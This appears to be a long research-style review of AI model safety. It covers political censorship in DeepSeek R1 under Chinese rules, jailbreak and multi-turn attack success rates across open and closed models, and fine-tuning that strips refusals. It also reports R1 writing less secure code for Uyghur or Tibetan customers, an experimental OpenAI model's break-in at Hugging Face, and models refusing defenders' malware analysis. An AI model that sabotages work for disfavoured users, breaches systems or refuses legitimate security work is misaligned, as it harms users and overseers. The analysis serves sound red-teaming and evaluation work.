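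Refusing to write a protest flyer is different from refusing to explain the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and American models almost never refused factual questions about Chinese politics in Pan and Xu's test. The Oversight Board's results do show, however, that a model can refuse political requests without any order from Beijing. For instance, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave the possible illegality of criticizing leaders in China as the reason for one refusal.

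### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the relevant articles:

- Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image.
- Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration before launch for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
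- Article 21 applies the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules. The agency's audits had a "strong focus" on how models answered politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which Pan and Xu quote. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia.

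A Chinese national safety standard, translated into English by the Georgetown University research centre CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), adds technical detail. China issued the standard on 25 April 2025 and it took effect on 1 November, too late to explain how DeepSeek trained the original R1. An earlier version, also translated by CSET, already covered a keyword library and sets of test questions, including some for checking refusals. DeepSeek's keyword filter fits that approach.

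The standard also covers non-political content. CSET's note on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* lists pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Chinese companies therefore had legal reasons to limit some ordinary harms as well.

It is less clear whether the rules apply to released weights. Pan and Xu write that all Chinese models need government approval before release, but the articles they describe regulate services. CSET's translation of the final standard also names generative AI services as its main target. Weights that people download and run abroad may not count as a service. However, AGORA's draft of the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also covers model development before the service goes online,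 including the safety of training data. If a company offers a chatbot in China and releases the same model's weights, those weights will therefore tend to retain whatever it trained into the model to satisfy the regulator.

Companies apparently don't have to build heavy filtering into a model's weights. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B answered almost everything when downloaded but was much stricter on Alibaba's chat site, so Alibaba evidently did most of its filtering on its servers. DeepSeek also had server filters, but R1's weights still filtered nearly every sensitive question.

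### Is regulation the cause?

Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training data were the main cause, each model should filter much more in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were less capable, or built for different customers, the gap should also appear on less sensitive questions, but it mostly disappeared on the 30 they tested.

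The timing also fits the regulations. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused 10% of the time, while the later ones refused 32% to 60%. But one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and they don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the filtering.

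Training data probably explains some of the official line, even if it doesn't explain most refusals. Osmonbekov also describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million documents linked to Chinese state media in a public training set. After the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 state-scripted news items, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than those of the original model nearly 80% of the time. American models were also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese than in English, GPT-4o 84% of the time and Claude Opus 88%.

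A model could therefore absorb government positions without its developer intending it. But that doesn't explain why R1, which normally reasoned at length, skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer on sensitive topics. Specific training is a better explanation.

### Attempts to remove the filtering

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the political filtering and called the result R1 1776. The retraining used 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human and model judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers.

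Naseh and colleagues later gave R1 1776 all 10,030 questions that the original R1 had filtered, and it filtered none. They also got the original R1 to fully answer 97.86% of the questions with their own jailbreak. They then had two OpenAI models judge which version's answer was more accurate on a sample of 600 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the jailbroken R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

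This is some evidence that the retraining made R1 less accurate on these subjects, but not that R1 1776 is usually wrong. The judges had to choose between two answers, so a small mistake in one could decide the result. The judges were also language models, and no human experts checked their decisions about obscure political facts. Naseh and colleagues didn't test whether the retraining had affected R1's refusals of harmful requests, which would matter to a company considering R1 1776 for a product.

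Retraining that doesn't focus on politics may leave the filtering in place. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models that Japanese companies had built from Chinese ones still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. The report also raises the concern that Europeans could meet Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing which model it runs on.

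These findings are compatible with R1 1776's success, since Perplexity had trained it specifically on the censored topics. The evaluations also measured different things. A model can stop refusing and reciting slogans but still leave out facts or favour the government in subtler ways.

### Political words and insecure code

Political training may also affect tasks that have nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the raw weights so that no outside filter could affect the results.

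The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination to each model five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model rated the security of the code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description. Lawfare gives a rate of 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%".

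Chance could explain that particular result. Each description had 250 answers. If the 19% also came from 250 answers and all the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 35. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, about three such gaps would be likely to appear even if the words made no difference.

The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike found that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. But it didn't report the average effect of each term or say whether it had adjusted for making so many comparisons. Its judge agreed with a human on 91% of 85 answers. A 9% error rate could create an 8-point gap if the judge made more errors on code for politically sensitive customers. CrowdStrike did not check the judge's accuracy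 on that code separately.

R1 failed more seriously in a follow-up test. It built a working website for a Uyghur community but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. In 35% of attempts, it also stored passwords insecurely. A website for football fans had milder flaws. CrowdStrike did not report how many times it ran either test.

Researchers don't know why the code got worse. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage certain customers. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this made its work worse in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. R1 might also have picked up negative associations from ordinary Chinese text, or written worse code because the description was unusual and distracting. CrowdStrike tested Western models with the same prompts but did not publish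 their vulnerability rates for each political term, so readers can't tell how much of the effect is specific to R1.

The distilled models are a problem for CrowdStrike's explanation. CrowdStrike found that the 70-billion-parameter version was often even more biased than R1, yet Naseh and colleagues found that this model filtered only 0.15% of their political questions. If filtering and insecure code came from the same training, a model that hardly filters should write normal code. The associations could have passed to the smaller model without the canned answers, but nobody has shown that. Giving R1 1776 the same coding tasks would be a useful further test.

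CrowdStrike's result on refusals is clearer. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the whole program in its chain of thought before refusing. Since CrowdStrike ran the weights without a filter, the refusals must have come from the model itself.

### Could DeepSeek have refused harmful requests just as firmly?

R1 filters political content strongly but is weak at refusing harmful requests. One could argue that DeepSeek chose these priorities, because if it could train R1 to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square, it could also have trained R1 to refuse requests for malware.

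The contrast looks largest when people compare plain political questions with jailbroken harmful requests. These are the results for R1 without an outside filter, or in Cisco's case possibly with one:

| Type of test | Political questions that R1 filtered | Harmful requests to which R1 gave no harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | At least 95% | 70% in Marjanović and colleagues' test, 75% in DeepSeek's |
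| With a jailbreak | 2% | 0% in Cisco's test, 14% in DeepSeek's |

R1 did filter political questions more reliably when people asked plainly, but under jailbreaks both kinds of protection mostly failed. Webster also found the political filter easy to get around and guessed that DeepSeek had done the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities. Internet Governance Project (2025) describes an informal test in Korean, modelled on Cisco's, that used ordinary conversation. According to its headline, the test got DeepSeek to call Xi Jinping a dictator.

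Even the jailbreak results for political and harmful requests can't be compared fairly, because the teams used different attacks. Naseh and colleagues designed their jailbreak for R1's political filter and could repeat it when it failed. For harmful requests, Cisco's attack was adaptive and DeepSeek's was not. None of these teams ran a fair comparison, which would use the same attacks, with the same number of tries, on political and harmful requests that R1 refuses equally often when asked without a jailbreak.

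Political content is also easier to filter than harmful requests. A model can do much of this by recognising names and topics and giving a stock answer, and DeepSeek loses little if R1 is unhelpful about Taiwan. Harmful requests often resemble legitimate ones from chemists or security professionals. If R1 had treated chemistry the way it treated Taiwan, it would have refused many students and researchers.

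The political filter shows that DeepSeek could train R1 to respond firmly to plain requests on chosen topics, but not that the company knew how to make R1 resist jailbreaks. DeepSeek could probably have trained R1 to refuse more plain harmful requests too, since Yong and Bach restored another reasoning model's refusals with just 50 safety examples.

It is harder to show that DeepSeek deliberately let R1 comply with harmful requests. The company gave R1 some safety training. A small team working to a deadline might put most of its effort into what the regulator checks and not test the rest thoroughly. People could fairly criticise those priorities, but they wouldn't show that DeepSeek intended R1 to help criminals.

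## Do Western open-weight models and closed models fail the same tests?

Nearly all the Chinese models in these tests are open-weight, while most of the American models used for comparison are closed. A gap in results could therefore come from differences between the developers or from the release of the weights. If openness is the cause, Western open-weight models should fail about as often as Chinese ones, and closed models should fail less often, wherever their developers are based.

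Some Western open-weight models fail safety tests as often as DeepSeek's, but others do much better. Closed models vary even more. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI estimated that finding a reusable jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker about $58, but found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself change the model's answers. It can indirectly affect the results of prompt-only tests, mainly because people who download a model run it without the filters that surround a closed one.

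### Eight open-weight models in one test

Cisco's January 2025 test of R1 included only one Western open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, which failed 96% of the time. That November, Cisco published a broader comparison, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which covered three Chinese and five Western open-weight models. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single-message prompts, chosen at random from Cisco's private database. For the multi-turn test, they had another language model pursue 96 harmful aims in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, using five general strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation.

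| Model | Developer | Single-message success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba (China) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai (China) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
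| Gemma 3 1B | Google (US) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The Chinese models had the third, fourth and sixth highest multi-turn failure rates. On average, single-message attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the Chinese models and 13.3% against the Western ones. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against the Chinese models, at 71% compared with 60%, but much of that gap comes from Gemma. Without it, the Western average is 68%.

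Gemma's low multi-turn failure rate may reflect its size rather than its safety. The version Cisco tested has only one billion parameters, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation before it produces anything harmful. It failed more often than Qwen3-32B on single messages, so its refusals don't seem unusually firm. Chang and colleagues credit Google's safety work but list the effect of model size as a question for further research.

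The ranking of the other models changed little across the five strategies. Mistral Large 2 had the highest failure rate under all five. DeepSeek V3.1 did better than Llama under four of them, and GLM-4.5-Air did better than Phi-4 under four.

The exact rates are less certain. Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both to write the attacks and to judge the answers, and they didn't report how often its judgments matched human ones. They also report 499 conversations "across all models". If that is the total for all eight, each model had about 62 conversations, and most of the rates have a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points. The rates for DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama would then be too close to tell apart. But 96 aims and five strategies make 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number for each model, which would make the margin about 4 points at most.

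Cisco's test doesn't show a divide between Chinese and Western open-weight models. Openness also can't fully explain a high failure rate, because all eight models tested are open-weight and their multi-turn failure rates range from 26% to 93%.

### How well gpt-oss resists attack

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best evidence that an open-weight model can resist a jailbreak that works on DeepSeek's models. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the four American reference models, which included gpt-oss. NIST's release did not give a separate figure for gpt-oss, but if 8% is the average of the four models' rates, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Ticong reports a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which suggests that the true figure was much lower.

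CAISI probably ran gpt-oss from downloaded weights, as it did DeepSeek's models. If so, neither R1-0528 nor gpt-oss was running behind a hosting provider's filters, and the difference in their results came from the models themselves.

Other results for gpt-oss were less impressive. It may only have tied with the best DeepSeek model in CAISI's hijacking test. Cisco's multi-turn attacks on the 20-billion-parameter version succeeded 40% of the time, though that was half their success rate against DeepSeek V3.1.

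OpenAI makes both open-weight and closed models, so its models also allow a comparison within one developer. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored models out of 100 for resisting three published types of jailbreak, one of which adapts to the model's answers. The larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with 120 billion parameters, scored 91.92, and the smaller scored 87.67. The closed GPT-5 fell between them at 90.21.

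Chinese open-weight models did even better on that test. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 98 to 99, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 at 98.46. Two closed American models scored much lower, Grok 4.1 at 78.07 and Gemini 3 at 70.35.

Deniz and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute left any content filters on because they wanted to test models as users encounter them. If they reached Qwen3.5 through Alibaba's service, the service's automatic moderation may have raised the model's scores. Developers can also train their models against published attacks, as DeepSeek may have done with V4 Pro. Qwen3.5's scores show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist familiar attacks, but they may be weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

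F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* also ranked some open-weight models above a leading closed one. In July 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 83.68 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 81.13, compared with 78.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that summer. Because F5's score also covers prompt injection, a model can resist FAR.AI's attacks and still rank below others on F5's list.

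### The cost of breaking a closed model

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of closed models. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a single attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks. This standard is more demanding than the one in Cisco's R1 test, where the program could use a different jailbreak for every request.

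The researchers used a jailbroken DeepSeek V4 Pro to generate or select 72 requests for each area, and reviewed them. Half were technical questions whose answers would have little innocent use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. The researchers then created 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. An experienced tester put together another 500.

The team tested the attacks in three stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones there, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72.

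The estimated cost depends mainly on how many of the random attacks turned out to be universal. In simplified form:

cost of finding a universal jailbreak ≈ cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal

For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks qualified, so someone testing them at random would expect to find one after about 16 tries. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would take about 56 tries. The full calculation also corrects for near-duplicate attacks.

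| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is FAR.AI's estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to break Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol, if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists at all. It is a statistical lower limit, because zero successes in 1,000 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The dollar amounts assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

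The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for the automated judge's errors to explain. Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

Those misses matter most in biology, where the judge overlooked about a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would appear to work on only 67% of requests, below the 75% threshold. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but this alone is weak evidence that it is safe. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten under the same rules, and the drop from ten to none is better evidence that xAI had improved its protection.

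FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which take more resources to run but tend to work best on well-protected models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore withstood many attacks that need few resources, but were not tested against the strongest ones available. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried.

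FAR.AI's leaderboard included only closed American models, so it can't show how these compare with Chinese or open-weight models. But it shows that keeping weights private doesn't ensure strong protection. Grok 4.5 failed against about three-quarters of the expert attacks, even though xAI controlled the service and could have added any filter.

### Open and closed models on the same test

One benchmark allows a more direct comparison of open and closed models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published results from Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard. These are the HarmBench scores, where 1 is safest:

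| Model | Open-weight or closed | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 |

Grok-4 did worse than R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Llama 4 Maverick. If the only closed models on the leaderboard had been OpenAI's and Anthropic's, closed models in general would have seemed to have a large advantage.

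HarmBench separated the models much more clearly than the leaderboard's four other tests. On a set of simple harmful requests, for example, all six models scored between 0.92 and 1.00. The models' averages over all five tests are therefore much closer together than their HarmBench scores, with R1 at 0.87 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.91.

Closed models look better in Cisco's two multi-turn studies. The median attack success rate was 16% for the 15 closed models in Cisco's 2026 report and 67% for the eight open-weight models in its 2025 report. Twelve of the closed models had lower rates than gpt-oss-20b.

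Much of that gap could come from a change in what Cisco counted. In 2025, it counted a conversation as a success if the attacker achieved the harmful aim. In 2026, it counted individual attacks, with almost five in an average conversation. If each of five attacks had an independent 16% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 58% of conversations:

1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 ≈ 0.58

Attacks within a conversation are not really independent, so the true figure is probably lower than 58%. The two studies also used different prompts, and the closed models were mostly newer. Comparing the medians therefore can't show how much safer closed models are. The ranges still overlap a great deal. Among the closed models, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off failed 88% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro failed 73%. The change in counting can't explain those high rates, because it would tend to make them look lower.

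Results for agent hijacking are similarly mixed. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, two closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova Premier, did worse than the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1. Some models attracted more attackers than others, but the researchers also compared the number of successful attacks on each model after the same number of attempts. They concluded that the ranking reflected differences between the models rather than in attackers' effort.

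### Closed Chinese models

Closed Chinese models are the hardest to assess because few testers have evaluated them. The Future of Life Institute's table, for example, lists Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max as "not evaluated".

The best available test is Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested ByteDance's closed Doubao 1.8 alongside Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL and three closed American models. Higher scores are safer:

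| Model | Ordinary safety tests | Text jailbreaks | Jailbreaks with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 97.24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 68.34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 75.44% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 78.89% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 58.68% |

Doubao, a closed model, scored 2 points below the open-weight Qwen3-VL under text jailbreaks, which is close to a tie, and 20 points below it when the attacks included images. Doubao led by 2 points on ordinary safety tests, but that comparison may be unfair because Ma and colleagues used a Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of the five test sets. This may have left questions that are unusually hard for Qwen models.

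On the text tests, both Chinese models did worse than all three American ones, including Grok. A Chinese university is unlikely to have designed the study to make Chinese companies look bad, so this is some evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models that doesn't depend on whether their weights are open. But the evidence comes from only two Chinese models, and Qwen3-VL did better than Gemini and Grok under attacks with images.

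Testing an open-weight model through its developer's service can partly fill the gap, because testers reach closed models the same way. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's API for the attacks on V4 Pro that succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. They didn't need to download the model, so the attacks could have worked even if DeepSeek had never released the weights.

### The two-by-two comparison

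This table gives the weakest and strongest examples from the tests above for each combination of openness and developer. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| | Chinese developer | Western developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Weak: R1-0528 complied with 94% of jailbroken requests (NIST). Strong: Qwen3.5 scored 98 to 99 out of 100 (Deniz and colleagues) | Weak: Mistral Large 2 failed 93% of the time in conversations (Chang and colleagues). Strong: gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of jailbroken requests (NIST) |
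| Closed | Weak: Doubao 1.8 scored 31% for safety under jailbreaks (Ma and colleagues). Strong: no example | Weak: about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 (Timm and colleagues). Strong: no universal jailbreak found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (Timm and colleagues) |

Comparing pairs of models within the same test is more informative than comparing the cells as a whole. R1-0528 and gpt-oss are both open-weight, yet their results in CAISI's jailbreak test were at least 62 percentage points apart. Gpt-oss is open-weight and GPT-5 is closed, but they come from the same developer and scored nearly the same in the test by Deniz and colleagues. Doubao, which is closed, and Qwen3-VL, which is open-weight, also had similar results under text jailbreaks. In these comparisons, the developer mattered more than whether it had released the weights.

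Openness is a more plausible explanation for differences among the models most resistant to attack. In FAR.AI's tests, the only models with no universal jailbreaks were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have several layers of protection. No open-weight model has passed a test that demanding, and one running without filters might never do so. Openness may limit how well a model can resist attack, but it doesn't explain why R1 and R1-0528 did so much worse than gpt-oss.

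### What releasing the weights changes

Releasing weights does have consequences for every developer, Chinese or Western, whatever its model scores on a jailbreak test.

A company that releases its weights can recommend a filter, as DeepSeek does, but can't make anyone use it. If it keeps the weights private, it can run every request through its filters. Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that a company with private weights can also restrict how people use its model and change the safeguards as new risks appear.

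This freedom also helps people with good reasons to avoid a filter. Hall describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. The commercial American models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

**Developers can't patch released copies.** When someone finds a new jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can retrain the model or block the attack for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

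Being able to repair a model helps only if the company does it. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The institute jailbroke the earlier one in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. A company with a closed model can withdraw the more vulnerable version when it releases the more resistant one.

**People can remove trained refusals.** CAISI has acknowledged that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Murphy and colleagues found in February 2025 that fine-tuning stripped the refusals from both R1's 70-billion-parameter distilled version and closed models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But fine-tuning a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer can inspect the training data, filter the retrained model's answers or stop offering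 the service. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute measures difficulty by how long its own experts take to break a model, which Davies called "a pretty rough metric". The experts took about 30 minutes to break the latest closed models from some providers and five hours for those from others, a tenfold difference that releasing weights can't explain.

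## What do developers' own choices explain?

R1-0528 and gpt-oss are both open-weight models, but a common jailbreak worked far more often on R1-0528. DeepSeek and OpenAI must have done something differently, but an attack success rate can't show whether a developer tried hard to protect its model and failed or barely tried. Developers' priorities show more directly in what they publish about their own tests and what they do to a model before release.

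On that evidence, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba either test less for dangerous capabilities than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do, or publish much less about it. The most likely reason is that they treat safety mainly as compliance with Chinese rules, which don't require such tests. Moonshot is a partial exception, because it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

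### Published safety tests

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models. Nine of those 31 models, or 1.1% of the 857, had results available by launch.

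According to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security site, SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities if they applied to a specific version of a model. For another 16 models, the companies published results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Antipov doesn't explain the timing of the other six. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed safety report on R1 came out 240 days after the model, far longer than that median. Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm, and the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation.

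The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. It is based on a count that averages about 95 releases per company, which must include many minor versions as well as flagship models. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and then released 20 small variants would have results for one model in 21. But minor versions can't fully explain the low figure, because SemiAnalysis also found no published results for 93% of the reasoning models, which tend to be newer and more capable.

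Neither article reports an equivalent count for American companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does compare the two countries. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). These are the overall scores and the grades in four of the areas:

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
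|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tries to bring those capabilities out, and whether outsiders get to test the model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented such tests, including tests on versions of their models that don't refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. The experts found little or nothing to assess for the three Chinese companies and Mistral.

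In a safety framework, a company states which capabilities it would consider too dangerous and what it would do about them. The five companies with frameworks were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek had none at the time, although it published its risk policy in December.

The large gap in the index is between three American companies and everyone else, not simply between American and Chinese companies. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. The index did not grade Moonshot.

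### Disclosure and safety work

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice, because companies control what they disclose. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply.

Z.ai and Alibaba both got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, an area that includes benchmark results. Meta and xAI got lower grades for current harms, but partly because of incidents involving children and sexual images, so the grades don't directly compare how the models behave. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, which is a stronger sign of unpublished work because that result is unlikely unless the developer has worked on the problem.

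Some testing also takes place outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a call for Chinese companies to register for safety assessments by CAICT, a state research institute. Chinese law also requires a security assessment before many public AI services launch. The lack of safety disclosures for SemiAnalysis's 813 models therefore doesn't mean that all of them went untested.

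The lack of published tests on biology and hacking is still a serious problem, especially for open-weight models, which a company can't recall. Unless outsiders get early access, only the developer can run these tests in time to affect the release decision.

The leading American companies also have gaps in their safety testing. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the models in the index. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and the experts noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers.

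DeepSeek also paid for Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, but the evaluation came out about three months after the model was released.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

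Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of Moonshot's announcement, that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both, then compared the resulting model with a version trained with them included.

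Moonshot's in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. It succeeded if it made the target run arbitrary code while the software's defences were on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%.

A best-of-three score can understate a reduction in the success rate per attempt. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% correspond to about 54% and 43% per attempt, so the removal may have made a single attempt about a fifth less likely to work. This is a rough estimate because some tasks are harder than others.

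Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports how many tasks the test included. The percentages would fit a test of only 21 tasks, of which the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released version 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. If results on different tasks are independent, Moonshot would have needed roughly 100 tasks to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

It is also unclear how hard the tasks were. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, never succeeded in running code of its choice in the ExploitBench tasks that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute gave it. K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, even after the removal, but such a large difference in results suggests that Moonshot's test was also easier. Outsiders can't check this while the test is private.

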